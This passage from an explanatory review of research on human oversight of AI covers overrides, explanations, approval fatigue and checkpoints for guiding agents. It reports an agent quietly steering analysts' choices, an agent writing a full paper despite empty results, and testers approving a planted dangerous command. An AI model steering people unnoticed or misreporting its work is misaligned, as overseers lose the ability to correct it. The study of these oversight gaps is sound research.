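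On the four questions of method, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time. When the agent favoured an option, 86% of analysts chose it, compared with about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. This 72-point difference means that the coin flip decided at least 72% of the choices. Even analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up, and the agent's lean changed the rate of switching by 53 points.

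The analysts had formal authority over every choice, but the agent effectively made most of them, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Unlike the uninformed superior in their model, the analysts were trained and could see the data and the agent's arguments.

These results do not show that the analysts became less accurate. Both options in each choice were defensible, so the analysts could not over-rely on the agent. An analyst with no strong preference between two good measures saves time and loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion. The trial could have shown a loss of accuracy only if the agent had argued for the wrong option in some choices.

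The shift in authority can still matter to the people who rely on the analysis. In the trial, coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so its preferences were split evenly, but a commercial agent might favour the same option for every user. Suppose 100 analysts would split evenly between the two crop measures on their own, but all use an agent that favours crop per hectare. At the rate in this trial, about 86 would choose that measure. Readers of their reports could mistake this for independent agreement among experts.

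The leans also seem to have affected the advice to the cooperative. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's leans on method alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's direct argument for expanding or ending the programme had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An analyst who watched for pressure only at the final step could therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

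Afterwards, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the analysts could correctly recall most of what they had decided. Over half felt that the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who asked these analysts to explain their reasoning would have heard sensible arguments, with little sign that they came from the agent.

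The trial doesn't show whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. It also had no group in which the agent stated a preference without arguing for it, so we can't tell how much of the 86% was due to the arguments. The agent also wrote the code, and agreeing with it may have been the easiest way to finish a task about a fictional cooperative in an hour. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, a weakness that is unlikely to account for a 72-point effect.

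### Which reasons people can check

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check its work by reading the passage themselves or by studying the summary and explanation. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos noted that both were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people accepted the AI's decision without checking.

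In the shop, the claim that a delivery is lost passes this test because the manager can ring the supplier. A calculation she can repeat also passes, and so does a statement about last week's sales that she can check against the till. The claim that customers are "ready for bolder colours" fails because she would have to predict the fashion herself to know whether the model is right. A rationale can contain both kinds of claim, and a well-supported sentence about sales may make the next one about colours sound more reliable than it is.

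This fits much of the evidence. Reasons helped with LSAT questions, where people could check them against the text, but made people defer more to the AI on the subjective criteria for health projects. The ordering game was closer to the LSAT because players could compare the model's claims about late deliveries with their own records, and scores were best in reasoning mode. But the clinicians who did better without explanations show that even an expert who could check the reasons may not need them.

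For decisions that are hard to check, a system could give the evaluator reasons on both sides to compare. Okoone reports that the researchers behind the health-project experiment suggest testing this, along with statements of the model's uncertainty and explicit invitations to disagree. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that two-sided arguments still shift people's opinions, so this approach would not remove the model's influence.

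Showing the AI's reasons may also be worthwhile when its recommendation is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay a loan. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, which participants could not have learned from the predictions alone. Participants who learned of this bias were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit.

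However, when participants' own bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and sex, so participants seem to have been avoiding knowledge of the discrimination. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these added to what they privately knew and made their decisions more accurate. If an organisation needs its staff to check the AI's reasons, an optional button that reveals those reasons may not be enough.

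## When overriding the AI helps and when it hurts

A manager who finds a mistake in the AI's reasoning still has to override the recommendation to correct it. Overriding improves performance only if she is right more often than the AI on the cases she overrides. Comparing their average accuracy across all cases doesn't show whether she is, because people choose which cases to override.

Suppose an AI gets a shop's order right in 90 weeks out of 100, and the manager would get it right in 70. In 8 of those weeks, the supplier rings her about a delivery problem that isn't in the AI's data. In another 20, she has no new information, but the AI's order quantity looks odd to her.

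| Weeks | Number | AI right | Manager right | Effect of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier rings | 8 | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Number looks odd | 20 | 19 | 14 | −5 |
| All other weeks | 72 | 68 | 49 | She accepts the AI's number |

If she overrides the AI only when the supplier rings, the shop gets 94 orders right, more than either of them could manage alone. If she also overrides the numbers that look odd, the total falls to 89, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. In general,

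change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (person's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases).

For the weeks with a phone call, this is 0.08 × (87.5% − 37.5%), or 4 points.

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't measure how much damage each error does. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention unsupervised pricing algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and sold thousands of products for £0.01 each, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A human reviewer who catches one such error may be worth having even if her everyday overrides lose a little money.

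### Sales forecasts

Companies have let staff override computer forecasts for decades, so good evidence on overrides predates modern AI. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Software produced each forecast from past sales, and planners could then adjust it for things like a coming promotion.

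An earlier account of the same research, Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, gives more detail. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. In three of them, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, this reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. (If a company forecasts sales of 120 and sells 100, the error is 20%.)

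Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones made little difference or made them worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a planner who makes a large change risks embarrassment and so usually has a good reason. Some planners seemed to make small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts near the top of the agenda, before they get tired.

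Downward adjustments also did much better than upward ones. In the three companies, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, perhaps because planners were influenced by optimistic colleagues in sales. Fildes and Goodwin calculate, with hindsight, that if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend this restriction, because a planner who knows about a promotion needs to be able to raise the forecast.

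At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than expected sales. They were adding a safety margin by instinct, much as the formula in the ordering game adds one by calculation. Their numbers were poor forecasts but may have been reasonable stock levels. We need to know what a person was trying to achieve before we count an override as a mistake.

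### Shops, warehouses and hiring

Overrides also had mixed effects at a car parts retailer. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* describes a field experiment there in which merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, raising it for products whose sales were still growing but lowering it for mature and declining ones. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful at that stage.

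*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in data from another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts when there was little sales history or when conditions were unusually uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they responded to pressure from others in the business or to badly designed incentives.

Some overrides change the timing of a decision. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept putting off orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

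At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells warehouse workers which box to use and how to pack it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures made packing slower. They attribute some departures to workers knowing something the algorithm doesn't and having a better solution. In other cases, workers take a bigger box because the instructions are too difficult to follow exactly or because they would rather not follow them.

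Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a bigger box and adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of packages that workers moved to a bigger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. A high override rate can therefore be a sign that the recommendations are impractical, even if they are correct in theory.

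Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) cite this result in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of judges that goes furthest in separating those who override well from those who override badly.

### What good overriders know

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In the large American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, an algorithm predicts whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the algorithm is older than today's language models.

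A judge's overrides are hard to evaluate because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared those 80 with the 80 that the algorithm rated safest.

Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release would be people the judge had kept in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the records of more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter ones had released more people.

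On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among people released by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin flip. The version Angelova and colleagues published in a journal in 2025 has the same main findings.

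The best judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The best judges did better than their predicted decisions, so they must have been adding something useful. Whatever the weaker judges added was mostly noise, since they did worse than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions.

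In a survey, the best judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, becoming much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

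Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, since judges may not know or admit what influences them. It fits the results from shops and warehouses, where overrides did best when the person knew something the system didn't. But extra information isn't enough. Every judge could see the defendant in court, and this extra information made most judges' decisions worse.

To find out who overrides the AI well, an organisation would have to record each person's overrides and check how they turned out, since seniority probably won't show it. This is easier for a shop, which learns every week what customers wanted, than for a court.

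### When people stop checking

Even people who could override an AI well may gradually stop looking for chances to do so. This matters because regulators often treat the power to override as a safety measure. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's outputs. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that gives four conditions for this to work: clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice.

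They also need a reason to make the effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI can weaken this reason so much that the final decisions get worse. A hypothetical recruiter illustrates his model. She always judges an application correctly if she studies it carefully, but she finds this so tiring that she would accept a 20% risk of error to avoid it. If the AI is 75% sure of its recommendation, the risk is 25%, so she studies the application and gets it right. If the AI is 85% sure, the risk is only 15%, so she accepts the recommendation and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

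Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others used one of three AIs, and he told them how accurate theirs was. All the recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

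| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weaker. Their accuracy was one percentage point higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage approached significance (p of about 0.05) only on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for being confident when right.

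The rates at which recruiters followed the AI also call for some caution. Two judges who are each right about 75% of the time would agree in roughly 63% of cases without seeing each other's answers, so a rate of 53% is surprisingly low.

Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get better results from a worse AI. This could only make sense if a person has to make the final decision. The 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if nobody had overridden it, about 10 points better than recruiters did with either imperfect AI. His model assumes that careful study always gives the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters who put less effort into checking the 85% AI may have been sensible. They lost accuracy because, on balance, they rejected too many of its correct recommendations.

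Recruiters rejected about 15% of even the perfect AI's recommendations, although they knew it was almost never wrong, and more experienced recruiters did so more often. Experience helped recruiters who had the 75% accurate AI and hurt those who had a better one, so independent judgment that helps with one system can hurt performance when a more accurate one replaces it.

Fear of blame can also affect whether people override an AI. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame if a release goes wrong when the algorithm recommended it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed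 the same, so judges weren't simply learning something new about the defendant.

Public attention can push judges the other way, towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before facing a contested election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges had the same right to override throughout, but how they used it depended partly on how a mistake would affect them.

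### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One common proposal for keeping people alert is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which covers techniques that make people think a case through. They can then compare their own answer with the recommendation, which should make it easier to notice when the AI starts going wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised experiment, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw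 the AI's answer and could change their own.

Schlicker and colleagues told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound also didn't match the sound wave shown on the screen, a further clue that something was broken.

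The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. They did worse than the AI at first but better later, so they were catching some of its errors. But from the second set of cases onwards, they did worse than people working alone, judging by the answers the second group gave before seeing the advice. Every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong, so 58% accuracy means the participants still accepted 42% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

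Deciding first made no difference to accuracy overall. In the last ten cases, people who decided first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this gap could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that deciding first protects people from a failing AI.

The group that decided first often had the right answer and then changed it. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in their unaided answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed changes in the system.

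A real AI would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient than a recording and a few details. The mismatch between sound and picture also makes it hard to say what caused the results in the last ten cases. But a real failure would probably be subtler, and a busy doctor would have less time to notice it.

The other evidence on deciding first is mixed. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, without any AI, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

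Deciding first can also make people stick with a wrong answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. In the pooled data on AI advice, people kept most of their wrong first answers. Deciding first might therefore reduce over-reliance in one workplace and increase under-reliance in another.

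However, recording people's first answers could also let a hospital track how often its doctors initially disagreed with the AI. A sudden rise would be a sign that either the AI or the doctors had changed, even if no single doctor noticed. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect failures because they can monitor many cases at once. They add that deciding first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes longer.

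Comparing the two sets of answers would also show whether doctors and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a health system should check this before relying on one to catch the other's errors. If both miss the same faint heart murmur, changing which of them goes first won't catch it.

### Limiting what people can override

If an organisation can predict which overrides will do harm, it could block those and allow the rest. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments in which Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, tried this. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts, but managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override it, since they may have noticed a new fashion that isn't yet visible in the sales data. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15%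 of revenue.

For each override, the company's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that the software predicted would do badly. Blocking them increased profits, and the overrides with the worst predictions turned out to be the most harmful.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The overrides that the software had predicted would do well were increasing profits, so blocking them too cost the company money. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block overrides selectively.

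Some of the harm may have come from the managers' tools. A manager had to choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm could set a different one in each. A manager who was right about a pair of boots in Germany might have lost money on them in Spain. Using a company's own forecasts to filter overrides is also risky, because the filter may reject the overrides based on information the forecasts lack. The results suggest this wasn't a serious problem on average at Zalando, but it could be in a business where managers' private information matters more.

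A stricter approach is to let people choose only from actions that the AI approves. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 people who each watched ten videos of a delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone got into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen showed six actions, and the AI left one, two, four or all six available and greyed out any others. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available.

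Participants with only one available action saved the most drones and decided fastest. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. The one-action group had little chance of error because the AI was always right. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, that group would have crashed at least one drone in five. Their performance is weak evidence about human oversight, because they had no way to override the AI.

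People with one action also felt less in control and found the work less meaningful. The difference in perceived control grew over time, and by the fifth video, people with two actions rated their autonomy about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with one. Having four or six actions instead of two made no clear difference, so even a small choice seems to preserve much of the feeling of control.

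Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Each extra point on the autonomy scale went with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. The link could run the other way, since people who are good at a task may feel more in control of it. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers consider motivation as well as accuracy, but their experiment took about 40 minutes, so it doesn't show whether people in a real job would become careless or leave.

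### How customers respond to a person's final say

All the experiments so far measure an override by its effect on the decision. When the decision is advice to someone else, it also matters whether that person follows the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering customers investments in personal loans.

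In the first stage, a machine learning model advised on which loans to invest in. Bankers saw this advice and made the final decision on what the bank would recommend. They changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality, measured by accuracy, stayed about the same.

In the second stage, the researchers invited customers visiting a branch to invest money provided by the study. Customers first made their own choices, then received advice from either the AI alone or a banker working with the AI, and then made their final choices. A third group also received advice from the banker and the AI, but it was labeled simply as human advice.

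Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans, and they ended up better off as a result. They followed it about equally closely whether or not they knew the banker had used AI. This suggests that the effect didn't come from a belief that a banker and an AI together give better advice than one alone. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that a banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, and found no sign that people followed it because they thought it was more accurate.

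The benefit depends on the advice being good. Customers who follow advice because a banker's involvement reassures them would presumably also follow a poor recommendation that the banker had approved without reading. A bank that keeps its staff in charge to keep customers' trust therefore still has to check the quality of what they approve.

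## When an agent acts and the person guides it

An override changes one decision, while an instruction in guidance mode has to improve orders the agent hasn't placed yet.

Suppose the agent has ordered swimsuits every week for four weeks and the software pauses. The manager sees from the record that the shop ran out twice and writes, "Keep more stock for the school holidays." The following Monday, the agent has to work out whether the holidays have started, how much more stock to keep and whether the instruction outweighs a week of poor sales. It orders 140 swimsuits instead of 120. It makes three more orders in the same way before the manager can see the results of her instruction.

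Her knowledge can lose value at every stage. She may not notice a problem, because she no longer places the orders, or she may notice it long before the next pause. Her instruction may be too vague to act on. The agent may misread a clear instruction, or keep following it after the holidays.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose demand doubles from 100 swimsuits a week to 200 just after a pause. The shop has no spare stock, the agent keeps ordering 100 a week, and each missed sale costs $4. Four orders pass before the manager can respond, so the shop loses 4 × 100 × $4 = $1,600. In reasoning mode, she would see the jump at the end of the first week and correct the second order, so the shop would lose only $400.

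The change won't always come at the worst moment. If pauses come every *k* orders and demand is equally likely to change in any week, the average number of orders that pass before she can respond is

(*k* + 1)/2.

The manager's average delay in reacting is 2.5 weeks when the agent pauses every four orders, compared with 1 week when she decides every week. The agent also sees the sales figures, so a good one would react before the pause. The delay costs money only when the agent misses something the manager would have caught.

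More frequent pauses shorten the delay but take more of her time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as filling an online shopping basket. The researchers first watched eight people use such agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

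In a task with eight steps of 20 seconds each, an agent might make a mistake at step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the person also checks after step 4, the agent repeats only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check saves 80 seconds, minus the time it takes. If the mistake comes at step 8, the extra check saves nothing. Zhou and colleagues' model weights these outcomes by the chance of an error at each step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

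In a test of the model's schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a check only at the end to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks.

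The experiment measured time but not the quality of the result, and people could send the agent back to the step that went wrong. The shop manager can't do this once an order has gone to the supplier, so the harm from a late check goes beyond lost time.

Many organisations already keep the intervals between human interventions short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

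### Vague and specific instructions

Detailed instructions leave the agent less to guess. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes a test in which agents did the same 12 tasks with brief instructions and with instructions that specified file locations and data formats. The specific instructions improved accuracy on most tasks, with large gains on four, including calculating a client's net worth. Accuracy changed little on five tasks. The agent cost about the same to run either way, but the longer instructions took a person more work to write.

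Advice on strategy can help even more. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), hand-written hints raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.24 to 0.83 on a set of hard workplace tasks. Letting the agent learn from repeated attempts added only 0.04. The hints supplied the main insights needed for each task, so the result shows how much guidance can help when the person already knows how to solve the problem.

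A specific instruction can also steer an agent more than the person giving it intended. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a research programme where the agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. Partway through, the researchers asked for bolder ideas and gave five directions as examples. The agent's next set of hypotheses included adaptations of all five. This resembles how the analysts who worked with a coding agent took on its preferences, except that here the people influenced the agent.

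### Changing the plan or changing the actions

Guidance can fail because the plan is bad or because the agent carries out a good plan badly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated these causes in an experiment with 248 people. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation, one action at a time.

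He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. The first could edit the plan before the agent started. The second saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Editing the plan is closer to guidance mode, because the agent still turns the plan into actions. Checking each action is closer to recommendation mode, because the person decides what happens at every step.

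The table shows how often the final result was correct, for all six tasks and for three that turned out very differently.

| What the person could change | All tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, and the individual tasks show why. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. It always missed a transaction unless someone edited the plan to split the step, and most people didn't find the flaw.

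The plan for the alarm was already perfect, so changes could only make it worse. When people could change only the plan, its average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, and the success rate fell by 20 percentage points. For the trip, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could correct this by checking the actions, but not by editing the plan alone.

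He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the actions brings more consistent benefits than involving them in the plan. The evidence is fairly thin, because involvement in the actions clearly improved the result in only one task, the trip. Involvement also took more mental effort and made people less confident.

Editing the plan did not help people judge whether to trust it. He et al. counted a person's judgment as right if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about half the time. Three of the six original plans were perfect, so someone who trusted every plan would also have been right half the time. People came close to doing this, as they were right in at least 75% of cases when the original plan was perfect but in at most 27% when it was flawed.

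The agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a perfect plan, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. This may be why people who could intervene in the actions specified an action themselves 445 times but gave the agent comments only 254 times. Newer models follow plans better, but they may still fail when the plan is good. In the electronics importer game, models from 2026 identified most of the hidden problems but still placed poor orders.

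### How people supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence on how people guide agents at work comes from programming. A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, while the user sets the goal and reviews the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers supervise agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

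Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten agent actions.

Users can approve these actions one by one or let the agent proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*, which reports Anthropic's data from February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

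These trends are compatible, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore be replacing approval with monitoring. According to Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some people may simply have changed the setting once they knew the product.

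By August 2026, Anthropic had evidence that approving single steps had become a habit for users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent proposed.

People may object to plans more often than to single steps because a plan contains more to object to, even if they read both with the same care. If a user objects to 3% of single steps and a plan has 16 independent steps, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Most single requests are also for routine commands that deserve approval.

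An experiment in the same article provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer requests, but the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

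*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves only a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later action. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal the error either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the code may contain no trace of a command the agent ran or a password it read.

People can also lose track of the work while feeling that they are still in charge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed and sometimes code with a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. They either ran general checks that couldn't expose the defect or misread the evidence when they found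 it.

In earlier interviews for the same project, one person described how inattention starts: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A manager who has stopped paying attention has little guidance to write at the next pause, even if the agent has been making mistakes for weeks.

Showing the agent's reasoning helps only if people read it. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

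These usage figures don't show which arrangement leads to better work. Users who approve everything may have easier tasks or be better at describing what they want. Anthropic found that sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. But a model rated both the person's knowledge and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of knowledge was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The model could therefore have rated some users as novices because their sessions went badly.

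### Experiments on how much to guide

A fairer test gives the same agent the same tasks and varies only the guidance. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, did this with a 23-stage system that takes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. They ran it on ten machine learning topics under seven arrangements and scored each valid paper from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptable.

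| When a person steps in | Number of points | Acceptable papers, out of 10 topics | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Every change of phase | 8 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Selected important decisions | 6 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Every stage | 23 | 5 | 5.19 |

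Guidance at selected decisions did best. On one topic, for example, the system was meant to compare eight ways of testing a statistical model. When it worked alone, all eight produced results of zero, but it still wrote a complete paper. In the guided run, the instructions included a check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison.

Early guidance kept the experiments feasible, while late guidance kept the papers' claims in line with their results. Late guidance alone couldn't make up for missing evidence and produced only six valid papers.

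Whether approving every stage does harm is less clear. The researchers gave the same guidance at a given stage in every arrangement that covered it, so stepping in at every stage should have provided much the same advice, plus approvals at the other stages. The researchers think those approvals added noise. But an approval without a comment gives the system little to change, and with ten topics, the difference between seven acceptable papers and five could easily be chance. The researchers also report both 6 and 19 as the number of interventions in the best arrangement, so it is uncertain how much staff time that arrangement takes.

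*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more tasks but no real people. In its comparison of three levels of involvement, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played both the person and the agent.

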